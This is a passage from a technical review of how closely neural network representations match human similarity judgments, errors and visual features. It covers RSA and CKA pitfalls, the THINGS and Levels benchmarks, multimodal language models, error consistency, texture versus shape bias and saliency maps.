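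RSA compares distances between representations, and inputs that differ in the simple feature lie much further apart than inputs that differ only in the complex one. This network therefore scored as very similar to networks trained only on the simple question and very different from those trained only on the complex one. Even networks trained only on the complex question did not score as particularly similar to one another.

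Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons. First, networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the complex feature first, the gap in variance narrowed. Second, a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which produce different geometries. For example, to work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can place its internal boundaries in different ways, and each placement discards different information.

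These were small networks on artificial tasks, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. It is still unknown whether brains have these biases. If models and brains both represent simple features most strongly, a high RSA score may mean that they share those features and little else. A low score is also ambiguous, because two systems can solve the same problem using representations with different geometries.

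### The choice of stimuli can settle the answer

All these measures take the set of stimuli as given. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels to measure how much that set matters. Two resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a known position on a flat map. The researchers compared this map with 27 representations of recorded speech in 15 languages. Because the map is a physical measurement rather than a human judgment, the study is about the method, not about how human-like speech models are.

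Across the 28 English vowel categories in the data, models trained on speech and audio matched the map better than simple sound-frequency features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. But two analysts who each picked five of the categories at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times that 0.0545 gap. The average gap was almost the same however many categories were used.

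The order of the models was more stable. Two random selections of 20 categories gave almost identical rankings of the 27 representations, with a correlation of 0.97. With five categories the correlation was 0.54, and it fell to 0.31 when the researchers left out the controls, which were untrained networks and an image model.

Broad categories also inflated the scores of weak models. Merging the 28 vowels into 12 categories raised the alignment scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Photographs from very broad categories could have the same effect.

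With the vowels held fixed, the choice of formula mattered less. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, although these fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 without the controls. Part of this agreement is mathematical, since RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the means, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains. This suggests that much of the disagreement Ahlert and colleagues found comes from the underlying data rather than the formulas. The settings within a formula still matter, though, since changing the definition of distance reversed several comparisons in the vowel study.

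### Human judgments change with context

Human similarity judgments are not fixed either. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that similarity cannot be a distance in a space, because people's judgments depend on context and are not always symmetric. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that a spatial model can fit human judgments very well if its dimensions stretch or shrink with the context. A standard network embedding doesn't adjust to context in this way, because it gives each image the same position regardless of what the image appears with.

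*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) adapts Nosofsky's idea to neural networks. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A fixed embedding groups the two vehicles, making the dog the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, people group the two animals and pick the canoe.

In the method, a small added network turns the embedding of the context image c into a matrix B_c, which has only 16 or 32 rows. The similarity of images i and j is then

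sᵢⱼ = (B_c xᵢ) · (B_c xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings after a learned transformation that is the same in every context. Multiplying by B_c strengthens some directions in the space and weakens others, so a deer can make "contains an animal" count for more. With one of the models, accuracy rose from 59.5% without the context image to 68.5% with it. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 15%, is this 9-point gain expressed relative to the starting accuracy.

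Part of the gain comes from how Born and colleagues built the test. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each trial into triplets, each made of the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. They acknowledge that this assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected one, which nobody asked the participants to judge. A model that isn't given the central image also lacks what people were comparing the other images with. The result shows that context helps predict people's choices. It is weaker evidence that context changes the underlying representation, because people could keep one representation and compare different parts of it.

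In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) found that context also matters when models are trained on human judgments. They trained vision models on judgments people had made of medical images and household items in different contexts, and the models' performance differed widely between contexts.

### Which people count as the standard

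Averaging over people hides stable differences between individuals, as the repeated THINGS triplets suggest. The same problem arises with brain data. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language comprehension in which people's brain responses shared a few dimensions, but these left out most of the explainable variance within each person. A model could therefore reach the ceiling set by how well one person's responses predict another's, and still miss much of each person's response.

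An average over one group, such as the online workers who judged the THINGS objects, also does not represent everyone. People who use the objects differently, or whose language puts the objects in different categories, might group them in other ways. A model that departs from the THINGS average could be closer to some of these people, but its THINGS score would not show it.

One response is to ask whether a model resembles a person as closely as another person does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose this standard for brain data in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) applies the idea to how a model's responses are fitted to a brain's, allowing only the kinds of transformation needed to map one individual's responses onto another's.

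The standard can be easier to meet than it sounds. When 30 people split 20 to 10 over a triplet, two of them chosen at random agree only 54% of the time, but a model that gives the majority answer agrees with two thirds of them. The model meets the standard because it behaves like an average of the group, which no individual does. The result also depends on the measure. Höfling and colleagues found that the best vision models matched or exceeded the agreement between brains in almost every visual region when measured by linear predictivity, but not by RSA.

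### Giving people and models the same task

In the usual odd-one-out comparison, the person reads instructions and sees all three photographs together, while the network receives no instructions and processes each photograph separately. If they choose differently, the cause could be the procedure rather than the representations. For the comparison to be fair, researchers should remove such differences before they draw conclusions about the model's representations.

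One way is to show a vision-language model all three images with the same instructions, as *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging* did with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The way researchers query a model can greatly affect how human-like it appears. *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* examined how a scene helps people and models recognise an object in it. Vision-language models came closest to people when queried in language. A test of their image features alone would have made them look less human-like.

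Unequal conditions can also favour the model. Researchers often test many layers of a deep model and report the best one, while a simple baseline has only one layer. Khaous and Wisniewski found that this choice accounted for 46% of the reported advantage of deep models over simple sound features, and they recommend comparing models at matched depth. They also point out that brain and model responses are processed differently before comparison, because neuroscientists average brain responses over repeated trials, while a model gives the same response every time.

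Researchers don't always need to test networks and people under equal conditions. The fixed embedding is the right thing to measure if they want to know how a network arranges images before it is given a task. But they need to give the network and people the same task if they want to claim that the network cannot make a distinction that people make.

### Which findings hold up

The gap between people and the original embeddings of the 20 vision models is real. The best model agreed with 53.7% of human choices, about 13 points below even the lowest published ceiling. The lack of context cannot explain much of this gap, because the sparse embedding fitted to human choices also gives each object a fixed position and still predicts 64% of those choices.

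A gap that remains after a flexible fit is also good evidence of a difference, because fitting tends to hide differences. The best fitted model still reached only 59.6%, though some of that shortfall may arise because the models had to predict choices about new objects, while the sparse embedding had already been fitted to every object. Large contrasts, such as those between trained and untrained networks, are also fairly reliable. In the vowel study, they had the same direction under all three measures.

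A small difference between fitted models, such as a one-point lead after linear probing, is poor evidence that the higher-scoring model was more human-like before the fit, or that its type of training or architecture made it so. Such a claim is stronger if the models rank in the same order without fitting and with other stimuli. Rankings based on a handful of categories are especially fragile, and scores from studies with different stimuli are not directly comparable.

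A few strong features can produce a high RSA or CKA score, so a high score does not show that a model and a person compute the same things. A specific error, such as a model representing lizards as similar to plants, is easier to test, because a researcher can collect new pictures of both and see whether it recurs.

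## Pictures of objects

Much of the evidence on how models and people differ comes from photographs of everyday objects, usually with the odd-one-out task.

### Better classifiers are not reliably more human-like

In 2022, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used the THINGS judgments to test whether networks that label photographs more accurately also arrange them more as people do, and found almost no relation. Across all their networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099. The format of the task does not explain the weak correlation, because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did score higher on a reference version that replaced human choices with the broad categories of another labelled image set.

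They compared networks that differed in one respect at a time to find out what affected agreement with people. Agreement changed substantially when they varied the training objective of a single design (ResNet-50, a convolutional network). Varying the design while keeping the objective fixed hardly changed agreement, although ImageNet accuracy varied widely. The number of parameters had no consistent effect.

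The training objective matters among the self-supervised networks. Some learn to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly and versions of different pictures differently. Others learn only to represent versions of the same picture similarly. The networks trained to do both agreed with people more often, even though the others were better at ImageNet.

Agreement with people also depended on training data. After linear probing, the image-text models and a very large classifier trained on a private Google collection agreed with 60% to 61.5% of human choices, more than any network trained on ImageNet. Without probing, their advantage was less consistent. These models had almost the same probed scores even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues therefore doubted that more images alone would close the remaining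 gap to the 67% ceiling. However, probing reduces the differences between models, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the extra images had no effect on the original embeddings.

Agreement also depends on the kind of object. To measure this, the researchers used a sparse 45-dimensional embedding of human choices. They kept only the triplets that this embedding predicts correctly, so that a perfect model could score 100%. They then grouped the triplets by the dimension most prominent in the two objects that people kept together. Models did well on food and animals. They did poorly on sports equipment and on objects associated with royalty, especially if they had been trained only on ImageNet. The image-text models and the very large classifier did far better than the others on sports equipment. Before probing, though, the image-text models were among the worst on vehicles.

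A linear regression from a network's features reproduced the leading human dimensions well, explaining more than 70% of their variance in most models. The fit was worse for dimensions that matter less to people's choices.

### Broad distinctions, fine distinctions and category boundaries

Three objects drawn at random from THINGS are usually unrelated, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so the THINGS scores are a poor test of finer comparisons. The Levels data set covers both coarse and fine comparisons. To build it, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet and grouped its classes into 717 broader ones, so that the many breeds of dog would not dominate. They showed each triplet to five people, out of 473 in total, and counted the majority's choice as the human answer. They told participants that they could choose by meaning or by appearance.

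The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each unmodified model picked the same image as the majority. Random guessing gives 33.3%.

| Model | Training | Broad distinctions | Fine distinctions | Category boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 40.1 | 51.3 | 92.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 46.0 | 88.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 |
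| DINOv1 | Self-supervised | 52.4 | 62.9 | 90.1 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| SigLIP | Matching images and text | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP, larger version | Matching images and text | 50.2 | 57.3 | 90.4 |
| Agreement between people | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

The main text of the 2025 *Nature* version by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues gives slightly narrower ranges of 36.1% to 57.4% for broad distinctions and 46.0% to 57.7% for fine ones, with DINOv1 as an exception. These ranges leave out ViT-L, which has the lowest score on both kinds of distinction.

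ViT-L also has the highest score on category boundaries, so a network can separate categories almost perfectly while arranging them very differently from humans. But the boundary test favours the classifiers, because its categories come from ImageNet's labels, which these networks learned to predict.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe the problem as one of global structure: models capture how similar closely related things are, such as different breeds of dog, but not the more abstract relations between distant things, such as dogs and fish, which look different but are both animals. The scores support a weaker version of this claim. Seven of the eight vision models fall further short of human agreement on broad distinctions than on fine ones, but most of them fall well short on both. The eighth, DINOv2, does worse on fine distinctions. Only DINOv1 comes close to people on fine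 distinctions.

The very low scores of the three classifiers in the table probably describe these particular networks rather than image classifiers in general. On THINGS, this ViT-L agreed with only 34.8% of human choices, yet Avitan and Golan measured 53.7% for a network of the same design. The scoring formula could be one reason. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used the dot product, which can make two images with long embeddings the closest pair even if the embeddings point in rather different directions. But the formula cannot be the only reason, because they also compared the classifiers with people's arrangements of 118 photographs, using a correlation that ignores length, and the agreement was still close to zero (0.04 to 0.08, against 0.49 for DINOv2). The details of training probably matter a great deal too.

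### Why the broad structure is missing

ViT-B makes a global error when it places lizards near plants and fruits. As a result, if someone gives the network a single photograph of a lizard as an example of an animal, it is likely to extend the category to some plants before other animals. In another example, from Lampinen and Greff, people and models see a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

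The training objective may explain why image classifiers don't always group animals together as people do, since it doesn't reward them for doing so. Training penalizes a classifier with 1,000 labels for confusing a lizard with a snake, but not for representing lizards as more similar to ferns than to dogs, as long as the classifier can still tell all three apart.

If this is right, broader labels should help, and *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that they do. The study compares a network trained to sort pictures into only eight classes with one trained on fine-grained classes. For each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, the researchers compared its distances to all the other objects in each network with the human distances. The network with eight classes matched the human distances better in every semantic category.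 Its table of distances also had the same blocks of related objects as the human table.

An earlier comparison seems to point the other way. Ecoset is a collection of natural images with 565 classes, whose designers hoped it would produce networks closer to human perception. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested four networks trained on Ecoset and the same four designs trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They concluded that the Ecoset networks were worse in most settings, probably because they had learned fewer classes. But their own figures are evenly split, with each training set ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. On broad distinctions, Ecoset was ahead for three of the four designs:

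| Network | Broad distinctions, Ecoset | Broad distinctions, ImageNet | Category boundaries, Ecoset | Category boundaries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.8 | 38.4 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
| VGG-16 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 60.3 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 63.9 | 91.9 |
| Inception v3 | 45.9 | 36.1 | 70.4 | 82.3 |

ImageNet's main advantage is on category boundaries, where the test uses ImageNet's own images and labels. The two training sets also contain different pictures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. The comparison is still consistent with the finding that coarse labels improve the broad structure.

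### Models are unsure about different triplets

People find some triplets harder than others. In Levels, the median response took 2.0 seconds for category boundaries, 3.1 seconds for fine distinctions and 3.3 seconds for broad ones. Within each type, people also took longer over triplets on which they disagreed, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.44. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore used response time as a rough measure of doubt and compared it with the uncertainty of the models. They measured a model's uncertainty as the entropy of its three choice probabilities:

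H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The entropy H is zero when one choice has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log 3, about 1.1, when all three choices are equally likely. If the same triplets were difficult for a model and for people, the model's entropy would rise with people's response times.

The unmodified models' uncertainty mostly did not track how long people took to respond. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 for broad distinctions, from 0.05 to 0.16 for fine ones, and from 0.21 to 0.43 for category boundaries. Response times are a noisy measure of doubt, since they also depend on how quickly a person takes in the pictures and presses a key. But noise cannot fully explain the low correlations, because the same networks had much higher ones after training on simulated human judgments.

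For comparisons between different kinds of object, the confidence of these models gives almost no information about when people would hesitate. This matters for anyone who uses a model's confidence as a warning.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

Levels shows the scale at which models and people disagree but not which properties they use. To study those properties, Mahner and colleagues compared the sparse embedding they had fitted to people's choices with the one fitted to the simulated choices of the image classifier VGG-16.

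Two experts from the laboratory then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension. They classified each dimension as mainly visual (such as round or green), mainly semantic (such as food or technology), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and few were mixed, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Using a language model's text embeddings in place of the raters produced a similar pattern.

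Mahner and colleagues also had the experts rate the dimensions of four more networks, because VGG-16 dates from 2014 and the finding could have been peculiar to an old network. All four relied more on visual or mixed dimensions than people did. One of them, the image-text model CLIP, had a smaller visual bias, so training with language seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

The human and network dimensions partly overlap. Similarities computed from the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. The overlap was spread across many dimensions, since it took 40 of the network's 70 to account for 95% of the variance in human similarities that all 70 could explain.

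Dimensions that look the same in people and in the network can differ in detail. On a dimension related to animals, people's embedding consistently gave high values to animals, but the network's matching dimension gave very low values to some animals and high values to some natural objects, cages and pieces of mesh. Similarly, a dimension that stood for string in people also covered other things in the network, possibly because they were thin and curved.

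Standard tools for interpreting networks did not reveal these mismatches. Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that drove each dimension and generated artificial pictures that maximised it, and both seemed to confirm the labels. They found the errors only when they looked for pictures that scored high in one system and low in the other. A dimension that seems to mean "animal" from its top ten pictures may therefore mean something else across the whole collection.

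To see how each dimension affects choices, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the choice probabilities changed across 10 million triplets. The dimension that mattered most was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. This contrast was stronger than the one found by counting dimensions. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions, so odd-one-out accuracy partly overstates how similar their representations are.

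Mahner and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in the human side of this comparison. People judging similarity have time to draw on everything they know about an object, whereas the first stage of recognising it may rely on visual features, much as a network does. The semantic emphasis in people may therefore come from a later stage that an image classifier lacks. If so, the finding would still be evidence against image classifiers as models of how people judge similarity, but weaker evidence about how people see.

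### Multimodal language models

Language models seem to differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) prompted two models with the THINGS triplets. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, and the researchers fitted a sparse embedding to each model's choices. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the published human embedding.

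The resulting dimensions included ones for animals, food, electronics and transport, and most were easy to name. The researchers also tested whether the embeddings could be used to predict which of 18 categories an object belonged to. They assigned each object to the category whose average position was nearest, which was correct for 83% of objects with the GPT-3.5 embedding, 78% with the Gemini embedding and 87% with the human embedding.

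Of the models' dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, the study's threshold for a strong correspondence. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Even so, more than half of GPT-3.5's dimensions and about a third of Gemini's did not meet it.

The human embedding has dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape, which is unsurprising because it worked from descriptions of the kind of object, with little detail about the particular photograph. In one triplet, people grouped objects because they were red, while GPT-3.5 grouped them by whether they were protective. Gemini had some dimensions for shape and spatial layout, such as round or densely packed, but none for specific colours such as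 red or black, even though it was given the photographs. Both models also divided some categories more finely than people did. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for vegetables and fruits, for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks.

Du and colleagues therefore describe people as more visual than the models, whereas Mahner and colleagues describe people as more semantic. The two results are compatible because people use both kinds of property, which makes them more semantic than an image classifier and more visual than a language model.

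Part of the contrast may come from the method, however, because Mahner and colleagues read the network's activations while Du and colleagues used answers to prompts. Du and colleagues compared the two methods in two open models, whose activations they could also read. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, similarities derived from its answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, but those computed from its embeddings reached only 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the difference was small (0.51 against 0.49). A vision-language model can give fairly human-like answers while the distances in its embeddings are much less human-like. The "human-like object concept representations" in the title of Du and colleagues' paper are properties of the models' answers, and it is uncertain how far they extend to the internal activity.

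Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also obtained the Levels results for the two newer Gemini models by prompting, so the same caution applies. They gave the models three images in sequence and required them to name the least similar one before giving any explanation.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 55.0 | 61.3 | 61.9 |
| Fine distinctions | 58.8 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
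| Category boundaries | 89.2 | 89.9 | 89.2 |

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues interpret these scores as confirming that vision-language models share the weaknesses of vision models, particularly on broad distinctions. That interpretation fits Gemini 2.0 Flash better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority on broad distinctions about as often as one person agrees with the others. Models can still score above that level because they are compared with the majority's choice, and vision models trained on simulated human judgments reached 66% to 69%. But the large deficit on broad distinctions was found in the embeddings of vision models, and by 2025 it had almost disappeared from the answers of a leading vision-language model.

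### Tests published in 2026

The gap persists in some newer vision models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision transformers, including DINOv3 from 2025, on THINGS, Levels and a third set of judgments about finer visual similarity. The models generally agreed with people less on broad distinctions than on fine ones.

The study's main question was whether people can understand a model's features. The researchers used a method called a sparse autoencoder to split each network's activity into thousands of more specific features. They showed participants pictures that strongly activated a feature and asked them to click on the place in a new picture where it would appear. Participants located features more accurately in models that agreed more with people on the broad THINGS distinctions (a correlation of 0.84). Agreement on fine distinctions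 was not significantly related to their accuracy. The sample of six models was very small, and the corresponding correlation for the broad distinctions in Levels (0.71) was not statistically significant.

These results also conflict with the Levels table, where DINOv2 is the best vision model on broad distinctions and the classifier ViT-B is one of the worst. In the 2026 study, participants located features best in ViT-B and worst in DINOv2, so a correlation as high as 0.71 is possible only if the models ranked differently on the same Levels judgments. The networks may have differed, since Colin and colleagues took their classifiers from a public library and Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained their own. The weakness on broad distinctions appears in both studies, but it is still unclear which type of training reduces it.

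*Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) uses a different task and a broader range of material. Visitors to a public website see two pairs of items, which can be pictures or texts, and choose the more similar pair. The researchers compared these choices with results from 12 widely used embedding models, the kind that search and recommendation systems rely on, and found only partial agreement. The multimodal models agreed with people most when both items in a pair were pictures, less when one was a picture and the other a text, and least when both were texts.

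## Features, errors and invariances in seeing and hearing

Similarity judgments show how a model arranges objects, but not which features of a picture or sound it uses to recognise them. Researchers try to identify those features by studying the mistakes models and people make, the image regions that affect their decisions, and the changes to an input that leave their responses the same.

### Errors on the same images

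Two systems that each recognise 80% of a set of images may fail on the same images or on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell these cases apart. For each image, they record only whether each system was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. The expected agreement is the share that two independent systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach by chance:

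expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each system recognises 80 of 100 images. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both to be wrong on 4, an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are actually both right on 67 and both wrong on 7, the observed agreement is 0.74, and the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. A score of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same images.

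*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of the score. For two equally accurate systems, a score of 0.19 is what we would see if one copied the other's result on 19% of the images and responded independently on the rest.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The images included line drawings, silhouettes and 1,280 hybrids that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The table gives some of the scores for the hybrids.

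| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections inspired by the brain, and it had the best Brain-Score results at the time. But it made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, and its errors were no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. On silhouettes, hybrid images and line drawings, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were closer to people only on the silhouettes.

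Differences in accuracy limit how high the score can go. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Two systems with those accuracies cannot score above 0.56, even if the weaker one fails on every image that the stronger one gets wrong. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their score can be higher, which explains part of the gap between people and networks.

The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the typical difference between human–human and human–model scores. They then reanalysed the model-vs-human data set, which covers 52 models and 17 kinds of image distortion. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. But every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking,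 so one cannot tell from these data which of two similarly ranked models is more human-like. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per system, chosen so that accuracy is around 75%.

### Texture and shape

The hybrid images come from an experiment that Geirhos, Rubisch and others published in 2019. They used an algorithm called neural style transfer to repaint one picture with the texture of another, producing, for example, an airplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. The usual summary of such a test is

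shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape on 20 images, the texture on 60 and something else on 20, its shape bias is 25%. The measure leaves out the last 20 images, so it does not show how often the network names neither the shape nor the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour the texture on 70–80% of trials.

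This "texture bias" became a standard example of how networks and people differ, but the test has several flaws. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often fills the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that pools evidence from the whole image. People chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have prompted them to think about shape. The textures also carry other information, such as colour and pieces of outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows hybrid images in which the supposed texture contains contours of the object it came from.

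In the visual anagrams study, removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training them on images with altered textures does. A change in the stimuli can therefore look like a change in what a network has learned.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one kind of information at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that they kept.

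| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

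Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The second claim goes further than the data allow, because the manipulations differed in strength. By their own measures, a 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. The shuffle may have done more damage simply because it removed more of the information it targeted.

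Comparing people and networks under the same manipulation is safer. Reducing texture lowered accuracy by about 2% for people and about 20% for the basic ResNet-50, so this network depends on texture more than people do. It also depends much more on local shape. Better training removed a large part of both differences without changing the design, and CLIP was close to people on all four tests. However, modern training often includes altered images that resemble some of these manipulations, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images.

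*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still show texture bias in the original sense, relying mostly on texture when it conflicts with shape. It also reports that guidance from language during training makes them rely more on shape.

### Distortions on a scale of human difficulty

Blur, noise and low contrast also reveal what a system depends on, but their settings are not comparable. There is no obvious amount of noise that corresponds to a given amount of blur. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put distortions on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers human accuracy. They used data from the model-vs-human collection. For each distortion at each strength, they computed

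difficulty score = (mean logit accuracy with distortion − mean logit accuracy without) / standard deviation without

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. Suppose the mean logit for undistorted images is 2.1, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a distortion lowers accuracy to 50%, the logit is 0, which is 7 standard deviations below the mean, so the distortion's score is −7.

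The images fell into four groups by score: almost normal, moderately difficult ("near"), severely difficult ("far") and extreme, which people could recognise only at chance level. Xu and colleagues left the extreme group out of the model comparison because people who are guessing have no consistent pattern of errors for a model to match. Studies that average over all strengths of a distortion include these extreme images.

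The researchers tested 31 models using two measures of agreement, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement considers only images that both systems get wrong and measures whether they give the same wrong answer. For example, two people who mistake a blurred dog for a bear agree on this measure, but a person who says "bear" and a model that says "oven" do not. For each model, the researchers averaged the two scores and divided the result by the corresponding score for agreement between people.

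No model came close to the agreement between people. The order of the model families depended on difficulty:

| Images | Ranking of model families by agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Near | Image-text models and convolutional networks above vision transformers |
| Far | Image-text models and vision transformers above convolutional networks |

The vision transformers made the least human-like errors on near images, though they were often at least as accurate as the other models. The convolutional networks did well on near images but very poorly on far ones, and their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and strong noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually point to the same answer in a mildly distorted image, so a network can make the same errors as people while using different features. Strong blur removes fine texture, which makes the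 difference visible.

Only four people saw each distortion at each strength, and Klein and colleagues found that models ranked next to each other cannot be separated using this data set. The family rankings are more reliable than the position of any single model, because each family contains at least nine models. But they do not show that architecture causes the difference, because the families also differ in their training data and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

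### Which parts of an image matter

Errors show when a system fails, but not which parts of the image it used. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes ClickMe, an online game that collects this information from people. Players teach a network to recognise an object by highlighting the parts of a photograph that they consider most informative. The researchers combine players' highlights into a map of important regions for each image, and have collected such maps for a large part of ImageNet. The maps are very consistent between people, and the highlighted regions help people recognise objects more than regions that merely stand out visually do.

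For a network, the researchers calculate how much its decision would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

importance of pixel i = ∂(score for the chosen category) / ∂(value of pixel i)

These gradients are noisy, so the researchers smooth them. One common method adds a little random noise to each of several copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. The researchers then correlate the network's map with the human map for the same image.

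Among earlier networks, more accurate ones tended to have more human-like maps. The best match came from a ResNet-50 trained to classify images correctly despite tiny changes designed to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. Its maps captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Agreement dropped sharply among networks more accurate than this one. Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in how well networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys. In their examples, some vision transformers gave weight to watermarks and backgrounds that people considered unimportant, which may be one reason for the reversal. Such features can help a network label ImageNet photographs if they tend to occur with particular objects.

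The decline is not inevitable, since Linsley and colleagues made networks' maps more human-like by training them to match ClickMe maps. It was also measured with gradient maps, which may not show what a network uses. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be very different from the effect of removing a feature. For example, a network's output might equal the strength of some feature, up to a maximum of 1. If the feature has a strength of 2, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. But removing the feature would lower the output from 1 to 0.

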